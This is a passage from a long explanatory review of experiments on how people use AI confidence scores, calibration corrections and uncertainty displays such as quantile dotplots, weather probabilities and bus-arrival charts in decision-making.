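In a second experiment, nine more people saw a chart instead of the score. The chart showed how much each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. Like people who saw neither display, they relied on the model about equally however confident it was, and they were no more accurate. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

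### A small gain in larger experiments

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports a gain in accuracy. In the first experiment, 445 people recruited online each judged either a person's income, a borrower's credit risk, or whether a student would pass. They worked without advice, with advice alone, or with advice and a picture showing the model's uncertainty as a single value.

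The model was a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose estimates a program averages. To measure its uncertainty about a person, the researchers made 100 copies of the record with small random changes and computed the model's probability for each copy. (Their second experiment compared this single value with fuller displays.)

People were much more accurate with advice alone than when working unaided. Showing the uncertainty as well produced a further, much smaller gain that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). People who saw the uncertainty also had confidence that tracked their accuracy more closely, and they showed no sign of taking longer to decide.

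The test statistic, t = 2.36 with about 150 people in each group, implies a gain of roughly 0.27 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues compared 36 people who saw a score with 36 who didn't. A study that small would detect a gain of that size only about one time in five, so their result is compatible with a small benefit. The subject matter is unlikely to explain why the two results differ, because both teams used a census dataset of 48,842 people with 14 attributes each.

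The choice of cases may also have affected the results. Marusich and colleagues picked cases on which the model had its typical accuracy, 88% for the income task, while the earlier experiment used cases spread evenly across confidence scores, which reduced accuracy to 75%. When more of the advice is right, a display that leads people to accept it helps more. Marusich and colleagues' participants also saw the advice immediately, whereas Zhang and colleagues' participants had to answer first and may have been reluctant to change their answers. The experiments differ in all these ways, so comparing them can't show which difference was responsible.

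Marusich and colleagues suggest that less accurate uncertainty estimates might not have helped. To check the accuracy of their own estimates, they computed the squared error of the model's probability in each case and showed that large errors went with wrong advice. But with two possible outcomes, the squared error is above 0.25 exactly when the model gives the true outcome less than a 50% chance, which is also when its advice is wrong. Almost any set of estimates would pass this check, so it isn't good evidence that theirs were unusually well calibrated.

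Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than the advice the model gave them, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw the advice alone. Most of the gain seems to have come from people moving closer to the model's accuracy.

Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues found much the same with photographs of plants and animals. They asked 201 people to choose which of six labels matched each picture. Everyone then saw the labels ranked by the model and could answer again, but 102 of them also saw a probability and a coloured bar beside every label. People who saw the probabilities got 57% right, compared with 52% for people who saw only the ranking. Always choosing the model's top-ranked label would have given 59%.

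The improvement was clearer for plants (46% to 53%), which participants said they knew less about, than for animals (59% to 63%). This display contained six numbers, so it also showed how close the second-highest probability was to the highest. The gain may not carry over to a display that shows only the highest probability.

### Explanations added to a score

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiments to give people a real chance of beating the model. They chose beer and book reviews on which the model was 84% accurate, about as accurate as people in a pilot study. They also chose 20 law-school admission questions, on which the model got 65% right and people got 67%. In the review tasks, participants earned an extra bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they couldn't reach by accepting all the model's advice. The researchers recruited 1,626 people for the main study.

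On the beer reviews, people who saw the model's advice and confidence score were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the model alone and 82% for people alone. People who saw the same display were also more accurate than the model on the other two tasks.

The scores were informative in the review tasks. For beer reviews, the model was right on 24 of the 25 with the highest scores and on 18 of the other 25. A reader who accepted the advice on the high-scoring half and used her own judgement on the other half, getting 82% of those right, would average (24 + 20.5) / 50 = 89%. Real readers probably do worse than 82% on the reviews where the model is less accurate, so the match with the observed result may be partly luck. The calculation still shows how a score can help someone do better than a model that is no more accurate than she is.

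The experiment can't show that the score caused the improvement, because everyone who saw the model's advice also saw the score. Bansal and colleagues tested whether adding an explanation helped further. For reviews, one version highlighted the words that most supported the model's answer, and another also highlighted words supporting the opposite answer. For the law-school questions, the researchers wrote short arguments based on a preparation book.

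None of the explanations detectably improved accuracy over the confidence score alone. On the beer reviews, people shown highlights supporting the model's answer scored 88%, compared with 89% without them. On both the beer reviews and the law-school questions, those highlights made people more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A program can usually find some positive words in a negative review, so it can produce a plausible case for a wrong answer.

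The book reviews were an exception. For these, highlighting support for the model's answer raised participants' accuracy by about 5% when the model's advice was wrong. Most of the model's mistakes on the reviews were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the model less after seeing several of them.

They also tried varying the explanation according to the confidence score. When the score was above the median (89.2% for beer reviews), the program highlighted only words supporting the model's answer. Below the median, it highlighted words supporting either answer. People then disagreed with low-scoring advice more often, but their overall accuracy didn't rise. In the review tasks, 18 of the 25 low-scoring pieces of advice were correct, so rejecting more of this advice could easily do as much harm as good. More participants found the model's help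 useful when a researcher chose the phrases (70% on beer reviews, compared with 57% for the plain score), but this version gave no detectable gain in accuracy either.

### Pharmacists checking medication

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester (2025) tested 30 pharmacists on a task from their own work. They compared a photograph of pills in a bottle with a reference picture, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each pharmacist did 100 checks with a model's help and 100 without.

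Half of them got help from ticks that showed whether the pills matched in imprint, colour, shape and score line. The others saw the same ticks and a histogram of probabilities. The program produced the histogram by repeating its prediction 50 times with random parts of the neural network switched off. Like the labelled photographs, the histogram was more than a single number. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

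| Bottle | Model's advice | Trials per pharmacist | Ticks alone | Ticks and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills | Reject | 22 | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills | Accept | 2 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills | Accept | 60 | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills | Reject | 16 | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the ticks alone (94.2%) than with the histogram (93.1%), and both groups did better than pharmacists without help (91.3%). Lester concludes that the histogram protected against advice to accept the wrong pills. That comparison involved two bottles and 15 pharmacists in each group, so the difference is 25 correct decisions out of 30 versus 23.

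In the third row, pharmacists who saw the histogram rejected about 6% of the correctly filled bottles that the model had told them to accept, compared with under 1% for the other group. Each of those rejections means a needless double-check. Lester thinks the histogram made pharmacists doubt the model and act more cautiously. That explanation fits three rows of the table but not the last, where pharmacists who saw the histogram rejected fewer good bottles.

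Across the 100 trials, the average pharmacist with the histogram accepted 1.2 wrong bottles and rejected 5.8 good ones. With the ticks alone, the average pharmacist accepted 2.3 wrong bottles and rejected 3.5 good ones. The histogram is the better display here if giving a patient the wrong medicine is more than about twice as harmful as an extra check, which it surely is.

A real pharmacy has far fewer errors to catch. Lester reduced the model's accuracy from 98% to 79% for the experiment and made 24 of the 100 bottles wrong, whereas the paper cites a dispensing error rate of 1.5%. If 15 of 1,000 bottles were wrong and the model gave correct advice on all of them, the histogram would cause about 50 more needless checks and catch less than one extra wrong bottle, at the rates in the table. Pharmacists would probably behave differently with such reliable advice, but a much larger share of the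 extra checks could still be needless than in the experiment.

Pharmacists with the histogram also made decisions 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster, depending on the type of advice. They were also faster than pharmacists without help, except when the model wrongly told them to reject a bottle. But the histogram group was younger, with an average age of about 36 versus 43, and the unaided trials used different pictures, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the display.

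### Radiologists given probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without a model's probabilities for various abnormalities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. They used a slider to rate how likely each abnormality was. The researchers counted a judgement as accurate if it agreed with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of showing confidence, because the comparison was with no model at all, but it does show how professionals respond to a bare probability.

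The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its probabilities moved their own estimates towards them, reducing the average gap by 18%. But on average, their estimates came no closer to the experts' opinion. Their estimates improved when the model was confident that an abnormality was absent and got worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. Seeing the probabilities also made estimates worse when a radiologist would otherwise have been confident that nothing was wrong.

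The model's output overlapped with the radiologists' own judgement, which partly explains this disappointing result. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its output with a radiologist's judgement would have scored 0.88. But a perfect reasoner would still have improved with that small amount of extra information, and should never have done worse on average.

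To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combine the evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(weight of the model's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

The weight is the factor by which the model's output should multiply the odds of disease. A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and allows for any evidence that she and the model share. In the version that best fits the data, radiologists underweight the model's evidence relative to their own and treat the two as independent, even though both come largely from the same X-ray.

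These two mistakes can occur together. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 70% chance of disease, which is odds of 7 to 3. The model's output alone would also move even odds to 7 to 3, but only because of the same shadow, so the correct estimate remains 70%. If she treats the output as separate evidence, she arrives at 84%, and even if she gives it half its proper weight (b = 0.5), she arrives at 78%. Giving the model too little weight would not by itself make her decisions worse, because she would move toward the right answer and stop early, but counting the same shadow twice can push her past it.

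The problem evidently persisted even though the radiologists had seen an explanation of the model and 50 example cases, and had passed a comprehension test before starting. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless it can be corrected, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the model alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the model's probabilities.

### When a score helps

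Suppose a model advises a doctor on 100 yes-or-no cases. It gives 60 of them a calibrated score of 95% and the other 40 a calibrated score of 60%. If the doctor accepted all the advice, she would get 57 + 24 = 81 cases right. On her own, she gets 85% of the high-scoring cases and 70% of the low-scoring ones right, or 51 + 28 = 79 in total. If she accepts the high-scoring advice and uses her own judgement on the rest, she gets 57 + 28 = 85 cases right.

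The score helps her because the model is more accurate than she is on high-scoring cases and less accurate on low-scoring ones. If she got only 55% of the low-scoring cases right, she should accept all the advice and the score would add nothing, which is close to what happened to the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study. Her cut-off also has to fall between 60% and 95%, because she would accept all the advice with a lower one and ignore all of it with a higher one.

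A score can also help people who reject good advice too readily. Suppose a second doctor is worse than the model at every level of the score and overrides the model at random. If the score leads her to override only low-scoring advice, she will reject fewer correct answers, though she will still do no better than if she had accepted everything. Marusich and colleagues observed roughly this kind of gain, which has some value wherever the law or good practice requires a person to make the decision.

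Both benefits can be lost if the scores are miscalibrated. If the advice marked 60% were right 80% of the time, the first doctor would make four fewer correct decisions by using her own judgement on those 40 cases than by following the advice.

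## Confidence scores that are wrong

Miscalibrated scores like the one in the last example are common because a model can learn to give good answers without learning to give accurate confidence scores.

### How a score comes to be too high or too low

A neural network learns by reducing a penalty on its training cases, usually minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the true answer. If it gives the true answer a probability of 90%, the penalty is 0.105, and raising the probability to 99% cuts the penalty to 0.010. Training therefore keeps raising the network's scores on cases it already gets right, even though its accuracy on new cases may not improve. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, call this overconfidence a well-known fault of modern networks.

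Averaging can instead make confidence scores too low. If every tree in a random forest should give a patient a score of 100%, a few trees trained on unrepresentative samples will give less, and none can give more to offset them.

Isotonic regression can correct both faults. It reduced the expected calibration error of Nizri and colleagues' rain-forecasting network from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points, and that of a loan-default network from 6.4 to 0.6.

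A correction like this holds only for cases like the ones used to fit it. Suppose a model is calibrated at a hospital where half the patients tested have a disease, and a general practice where only 10% have it starts using the same model. A score of 80% for "disease present" meant odds of 4 to 1 at the hospital. If the disease affects the measurements in the same way in both places, the odds at the practice are nine times lower, or 4 to 9, and the advice is right only 31% of the time. But "disease absent" with a score of 80% is now right 97% of the time. The same move has made one score far too high and the other too low. To repair them, someone has to collect outcomes at the practice. (A new population may also include patients unlike any the model has seen, which is a separate problem.)

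### Whether users notice

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people which of three American cities a photograph showed. Each person answered, saw a simulated model's answer and confidence score, and then answered again. The model was right 70% of the time for everyone, and people working alone were right about 65% of the time. The three groups of 42 differed only in the model's average confidence score, which was 60, 70 or 80%.

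After ten practice photographs without feedback, 11 of the 42 people using the overconfident model recognised that it was overconfident, and 12 of the 42 using the underconfident model recognised that it was underconfident. Most of the others thought the scores were about right. The three groups trusted the model about equally.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants which kind of model they had, marked their answers during practice, and then told them how accurate the model had been. This time, 31 of 42 recognised the overconfidence and 32 of 42 the underconfidence. The table shows the results for the next 30 photographs. The paper measures adoption of wrong advice as "misuse" and rejection of right advice as "disuse".

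| Average score | Told about it? | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | No | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | No | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct) | Yes | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

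The levels of misuse and disuse are hard to interpret. The paper reports that the first group with correct scores adopted 57% of the advice overall. That would be impossible if they took 28% of the wrong advice and 27% of the right advice, so the rates must have different denominators. The comparisons between groups are still informative. Confidence scores that were ten points too high or too low removed about 40% of the benefit of having advice.

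Telling people about the overconfidence made them adopt wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often, and their accuracy didn't detectably improve. Telling people about the underconfidence had almost no effect on these outcomes. In both cases, people lowered their trust in the model's answers as well as in its scores, although in principle anyone who knew that the scores were ten points too high could have just subtracted ten. Average trust in the answers fell from 5.2 to 4.4 for the overconfident model and from 5.0 to 4.4 for the underconfident one, though both models were as accurate as before.

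Li and colleagues suggest that people judge a program as they would a coworker, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for lack of skill. The wording of the warning may also have lowered trust. Its example of overconfidence was a model with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, which is twice the real gap. Because the warning always came with feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two lowered trust.

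### Confident labels on wrong answers

In the city experiment, the wrong scores were off by the same amount on average throughout. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested a harsher case in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026). They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered, saw a simulated model's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The model got 10 of the 20 puzzles right, while people in a pilot study got about 26% right.

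The confidence label was correct on eight puzzles, showing high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. It was misleading on seven and medium on the other five. The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was correct and by 2 points when it was misleading.

Both kinds of reliance error increased with the misleading labels. An odds measure of abandoning a right answer for wrong advice rose from 0.14 to 0.46. A similar measure of keeping a wrong answer despite right advice rose from 0.54 to 6.29. A value above 1 means that people kept the wrong answer more often than they corrected it, so they usually rejected correct advice they needed when it was labeled "low confidence". Participants also rated advice labeled high-confidence as more useful than advice labeled low-confidence (2.48 against 1.87 out of 4). Whether the label was justified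 made much less difference to the ratings (2.21 against 2.09).

Fregosi and colleagues call labels "calibrated" when following them leads to the right decision, which isn't the usual meaning. A calibrated model is right on about 60 of every 100 cases that it scores at 60%, and under the paper's definition all 60 of those correct answers might count as miscalibrated. The experiment shows how strongly people follow a confidence label, since the researchers decided when following it would help. The two conditions also used different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the gap between them may reflect the puzzles' difficulty.

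### Scores altered on purpose

If people don't respond to a calibrated score as they should, a different number might lead them to better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) looked for such a number in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They used four yes-or-no tasks: dating a painting, recognising a city, spotting sarcasm and guessing whether someone had a high income. The "model" was the average answer of an earlier group of people, and its scores were roughly calibrated.

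The researchers first recorded how people moved a slider between the two answers before and after seeing the advice. People changed their response only about half the time. From these records the researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to a piece of advice, and another to predict how far they would move. They then searched for the change to the scores that would make these simulated people most accurate. If c is the original score and A is its log odds, ln[c/(1 − c)], the altered score is

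1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β)).

The search sets α and β, which can't be negative. When both equal 1, for example, a score of 50% becomes 73%, 60% becomes 80%, and 90% becomes 96%. The advice stays the same, and a higher score never ends up below a lower one.

Among new American participants, 50 per task, the altered scores improved accuracy more than the original scores did on nearly all the tasks. In a British sample, the advantage was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The advantage across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

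An extra experiment in the paper's appendix suggests why the altered scores helped. Vodrahalli and colleagues showed about 25 people the same very high confidence beside every piece of advice on the paintings, so the scores gave no information about which advice to doubt. This group's final accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 82.7% for people who saw the altered scores and 79.2% for those who saw the original ones. All three groups had started at about 70%. The groups are too small to rank, but showing the same confidence every time did no visible harm. The altered scores probably helped mainly by making people follow the advice more often, since it was more accurate than they were. The advice was 90% accurate, so accepting all of it would have beaten every group.

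This also explains why overconfidence helped here but did harm in the city experiment by Li and colleagues. Pushing people towards the advice helps when the advice is usually right in the cases where they disagree with it. If people's errors were unrelated to the model's, then when only one of them was right, it would have been the model 84% of the time for the paintings, 57% for sarcasm and 56% for Li and colleagues' photographs. As this would predict, the paintings showed one of the larger gains, and Vodrahalli and colleagues report that tasks with more accurate advice benefited more. A designer who can't be sure that the model is much better than its users has little reason to exaggerate its confidence.

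### Correcting for how people weigh probabilities

Nizri and colleagues altered scores for a different reason. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes how people choose between risky options. According to the theory, people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. The paper uses the theory's standard weighting function,

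w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

where p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight it gets in a decision, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, people would take every probability at face value. Tversky and Kahneman's own estimate for gains was 0.61, while Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, a value that an international survey had fitted to Americans.

| Stated probability | Acted on as (γ = 0.61) | Acted on as (γ = 0.71) |
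|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 17% |
| 50% | 42% | 46% |
| 90% | 71% | 79% |
| 99% | 91% | 95% |

The correction runs the function backwards. With γ = 0.71, a program that wants people to act on an 80% chance as 80% has to display about 91%, and for a 10% chance it has to display about 4.5%. There is no simple formula for the exact inverse, so Nizri and colleagues used an approximation:

p^(1/γ) / [p^(1/γ) + (1 − p)^(1/γ)]^(1/γ).

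It is off by less than one point on average, but the error is larger for high scores. For a true 80%, it gives 94%, which the original function converts back to 84% instead of 80%.

In the rain experiment, 150 people saw a forecast for each of 20 days, rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, and then learned whether it had rained. In the loan experiment, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve each of 20 loans, saw the predicted chance of repayment, could revise their rating, and learned the outcome. Different groups saw the network's raw or calibrated probabilities, with or without the prospect-theory correction. Others saw corrected probabilities followed by random outcomes.

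Calibration removed about nine-tenths of the network's calibration error, but on its own it barely changed what people did. Forecasts and ratings correlated most strongly when the probabilities were both calibrated and corrected, although in the loan experiment the advantage over corrected but uncalibrated probabilities wasn't statistically significant. Participants reported about the same trust in all the versions with real outcomes.

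A higher correlation doesn't mean better decisions. Nizri and colleagues open with a couple planning an outdoor wedding who would sensibly move it indoors at a 30% chance of rain. A couple who always moved it above 30% and never below would be deciding well, but their choices would correlate less with the forecast than those of someone whose willingness to move it rose steadily with the chance of rain. The correction also spreads the displayed numbers towards 0 and 100%, which can raise a correlation by itself, because the same random variation in people's ratings matters less when the forecasts differ more. The group with random outcomes saw similarly spread numbers and had a low correlation, but they were also learning that the forecasts were worthless, so their results don't show whether the spread contributed to the higher correlation.

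### Matching the score to the user's own confidence

Even someone who weighs every probability perfectly may be unable to make the best use of a calibrated score. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove this for yes-or-no decisions in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They assume that a rational user who would treat a patient at one score would also treat her at a higher one, if nothing else changed. Here is a hypothetical case with 200 patients in which that rule fails.

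| Doctor's own view | Model's score for disease | Patients | With the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 40% | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Likely | 60% | 80 | 52 (65%) |
| Unlikely | 40% | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Unlikely | 60% | 20 | 8 (40%) |

The model is calibrated, since 40 of the 100 patients with a score of 40% have the disease, as do 60 of the 100 with a score of 60%. But among the patients the doctor thinks are likely to have the disease, it is more common in those with the lower score. This could happen if she examines patients and the model uses only their blood tests. If she suspects disease despite reassuring blood tests, she has probably noticed something important when examining the patient. If the blood tests look bad too, they may be her only reason for suspecting it.

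Suppose a needless treatment does 7 units of harm and a missed case does 3, so a doctor should treat when the risk is above 70%. The best policy is to treat only the 20 patients in the top row, whose score is 40%. This causes 280 units of harm. But if the doctor trusts higher scores more, treating those 20 means she will also treat the 80 patients with a score of 60%, which brings the total to 320. Her best option is then to treat nobody, for a total of 300.

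Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a model's score perfectly aligned with its user if the outcome is at least as common in one group of cases as in another whenever the score and the user's confidence are both at least as high in the first group. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this condition, which is 15 percentage points in the example. They prove that with perfect alignment, some policy of trusting higher scores more is optimal.

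A program can achieve alignment by calibrating the scores separately for each level of the user's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the doctor first says whether she thinks disease is likely. If she thinks it is, the screen shows 80% where the model's original score was 40%, and 65% where it was 60%. She can then treat everyone above 70% and get the best result.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the idea on people in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). They recruited 703 people for a card game, 302 of them only to supply data for the realignment. In each of 24 rounds, the player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, estimated how likely a randomly picked card was to be red, and guessed its colour. The player then saw a calibrated score for red and could revise both answers.

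The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards to show. If two piles had the same score but one was redder, players in the misaligned group tended to see too few red cards from the redder pile and too many from the other, so they were less confident in red when it was more likely. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in this group, compared with 0.06 in a group that saw unbiased samples and 0.10 in one whose samples exaggerated the difference between the piles.

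When players had first guessed the less common colour, those in the two better-aligned groups went on to choose the right one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the misaligned group. But the groups differed in the players' own evidence, not in the display. The theory doesn't seem to explain the gap either, because the best result a rational player could get was almost the same in each group. A fourth group better shows what a designer could gain, because its players saw cards biased in the same way as the misaligned group's, but with realigned scores. The alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and players chose the better colour about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong.

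Alignment may also make a score easier to learn from. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a user who learns the outcome after every decision. If she has 4 levels of confidence and there are 12 possible scores, she generally has to learn what to do in each of 48 combinations. If the scores are aligned, she only has to learn four cut-off scores, one for each level of her confidence. In general, the total payoff lost while learning over T decisions can grow at least as fast as √(number of confidence levels × number of scores × T). With alignment, an algorithm can keep the loss to about √(number of confidence levels × T × log T), however many scores there are. These results concern algorithms, and people may learn more slowly.

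### Users who read the number correctly

An altered score can harm a user who takes it at face value. Suppose a doctor is 85% sure of her answer and the model disagrees with a true score of 80%, which the program displays as 91% to allow for probability weighting. Under the assumptions of the rule in the previous section, her answer has a 59% chance of being right, so she should keep it. But because the displayed 91% is higher than her own 85%, she switches to the model's answer.

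Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their altered scores can mislead users, and say the method isn't ready for practical use. They tested no experts and didn't study how people adapt over time. A radiologist who uses a program every day might learn that its "91%" means 80% and start discounting it. A correction fitted to her old habits would then be wrong. If she found out that the scores were inflated on purpose, she might also lose faith in the advice itself, as people did when Li and colleagues warned them. Li and colleagues ask whether regulators should forbid even well-meant changes, since the same technique could push users into choices that are bad for them.

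Defenders of altered scores can argue that an accurate score also misleads people who misread it. If nine in ten users treat 80% as 70%, showing the accurate score to suit the tenth isn't obviously fairer. This argument is reasonable when a designer knows how a particular program's users respond, but the experiments so far report only averages across online volunteers. A single correction will overshoot for some users, and in a hospital those are likely to include the people who have learned to use probabilities well.

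The objection mostly doesn't apply to aligned scores. A program that calibrates separately for each level of the user's confidence still produces calibrated scores, so a doctor who believes them isn't deceived. But the score already takes her opinion into account. If she sees 65% and raises it because she also suspects disease, she counts her suspicion twice, much as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' trial seem to have counted the same X-ray twice. The screen would need a note that the score includes her opinion. The program also needs her confidence level before it can show a score, and enough past cases at each level to calibrate them separately, which few hospitals will have for a single doctor.

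## Ranges, distributions and sets of possible answers

However well a program corrects its scores, Patients A and B both still get 60%, because a single number can't show how firm an estimate is, as a range can. In the earlier example, the five versions of the model put A's risk between 58 and 62% and B's between 20 and 95%. If the screen showed those ranges, B's doctor could see that the 60% is too uncertain to rely on.

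A range can describe an estimate or an outcome, and the difference affects whether anyone can later check it. B's range describes an estimate of her risk. She will turn out either to have the disease or not, so nobody will ever observe whether her risk was really 20% or 95%. A forecast that tonight's low will be between 29 and 41°F describes an outcome, and by morning everyone will know whether the temperature fell inside the range.

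An interval plot draws a range as a bar, without showing which values inside it are more likely. A density plot shows this with a curve that is higher over more likely values. But to find the chance of a value below some limit, the user has to judge what share of the area under the curve lies to the left of that limit. *When(ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) introduced the quantile dotplot, which replaces that area with dots that people can count. To draw 20 dots, a program finds the values with 2.5%, 7.5%, 12.5% and so on up to 97.5% of the distribution below them. It draws a dot at each, stacking those that are close together, so each dot stands for a 5% chance. In the paper's experiment, people's probability estimates had about 1.15 times less variance with dotplots than with density plots.

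### Salting the roads

Some of the evidence for such displays comes from weather forecasting, where Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc at the University of Washington studied whether the public could use probabilities. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes an experiment in which 304 students each ran an imaginary road-maintenance company for 120 winter days. Each day they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads, or do nothing and pay a $6,000 penalty if it froze. Salting is cheaper in the long run when the chance of freezing is above 1,000/6,000, or 16.7%.

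The company can't work out the chance of 32°F or below from a forecast of 35°F alone. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°F, that chance is about 7%, and the company should not salt the roads. With a standard deviation of 3.5°F the chance is about 20%, and with 7°F it is about 33%, so the company should salt in both cases.

Some students saw only the temperature. Others also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth group saw no probability, only the temperature and a program's advice on whether to salt, based on the 16.7% threshold. Half the forecasts were twice as inaccurate as the rest. For students who saw the more accurate forecasts first, the table shows how much more their decisions would cost per day, on average over the long run, than the best possible decisions.

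| Display | More accurate forecasts | Less accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 |

Students who saw the chance of freezing also trusted the forecasts more than those who saw the temperature alone, and seeing it as a percentage or a frequency made little difference. But among students who started with the less accurate forecasts, the four displays gave about the same results. The benefit seems to depend on people not having already learned to ignore the forecasts.

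The students' typical mistake was to treat a low probability as if it were zero. When the chance of freezing was 17 to 23%, salting was the better choice, but students who saw a percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. Seeing the chance of freezing, in either form, still helped overall. Students who saw it salted less often than the others when it was below 17% (16% of the time, compared with 26%) and more often across all days above that threshold (77%, compared with 70%). When LeClerc asked about their strategy, few students described a clear cut-off, but the averages for those who did were 31% and 27 days out of 100, well above the 16.7% at which salting became the better choice.

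In a later experiment, other students saw the probability and the advice together. They made better decisions than students who saw only the temperature, and LeClerc recommends the combination. But they still often failed to salt on days with a 17 to 23% chance. They made this mistake on 60% of those days when the probability was shown as a percentage and 51% when it was shown as a frequency, compared with 55% for students who saw only the temperature.

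*Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) reports that numerical probabilities help a broad range of users, whatever their education, as long as the format suits the decision. The road-salting display suited its decision very closely because it gave the chance of crossing the one temperature that mattered, but many decisions have no such threshold.

### Catching a bus

Suppose a bus will probably come in about 11 minutes, and a dotplot shows its possible arrival times with 20 dots. There is 1 dot at minute 8, 2 at minute 9, 4 at minute 10, 5 at minute 11, 4 at minute 12, 2 at minute 13, and 1 each at minutes 14 and 15. A passenger who reaches the stop at minute 10 misses the bus in 3 of the 20 cases. How early she should get there depends on how much worse she finds missing the bus than waiting for it. The table covers two cases, one where missing the bus is as bad as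 waiting 10 minutes and one where it is as bad as waiting 40.

| Reach the stop at | Chance of missing the bus | Average wait (none if missed) | Total cost if a miss equals 10 minutes | Total cost if a miss equals 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 8 | 0% | 3.2 min | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Minute 9 | 5% | 2.25 min | 2.75 | 4.25 |
| Minute 10 | 15% | 1.4 min | 2.9 | 7.4 |

She should reach the bus stop at minute 9 if she is going to a casual lunch, and at minute 8 if she is going to an important meeting. She can work out either time from the dots. Text such as "85% chance that the bus comes in 10 minutes or later" would be true, but it would steer her toward a time that is best for neither trip.

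Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, tested whether people decide better with such displays. They analysed the decisions of 408 people, who were each given one scenario and chose when to go to a transit stop in 40 rounds of it. In one of the scenarios, participants earned 8 coins for every minute at home watching television and 14 for every minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for every minute at the stop. The researchers exchanged the coins for real money. To remove luck from the results, they scored each choice by its average payoff over all possible arrival times, as a percentage of the best average payoff available.

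People who saw a dotplot with 50 dots reached 97% of the best payoff by the last round, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only the most likely arrival time. Their decisions also varied less. People did nearly as well with a 20-dot dotplot or with a cumulative curve, which shows the chance that the bus is still to come at each minute. They did less well with interval plots and density plots.

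Text that gave the time with a 99% or 60% chance of catching the bus worked almost as well as 20 dots, but text that gave the time with an 85% chance was hardly better than no uncertainty information. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people may have read 85% as almost certain, much like 99%, and taken too many risks. They don't claim that 99% or 60% would work elsewhere, because the best level depends on what people stand to lose. A designer choosing one level for all users can't know in advance which will suit them.

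People sometimes confuse uncertainty with other information. Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people shown a range for the day's high temperature can mistake its lower end for the overnight low. In their own pilot tests, passengers took a note that a bus was running late to mean that its arrival time was uncertain, although the prediction already allowed for the delay, so the researchers removed the note.

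### A range around a yes-or-no prediction

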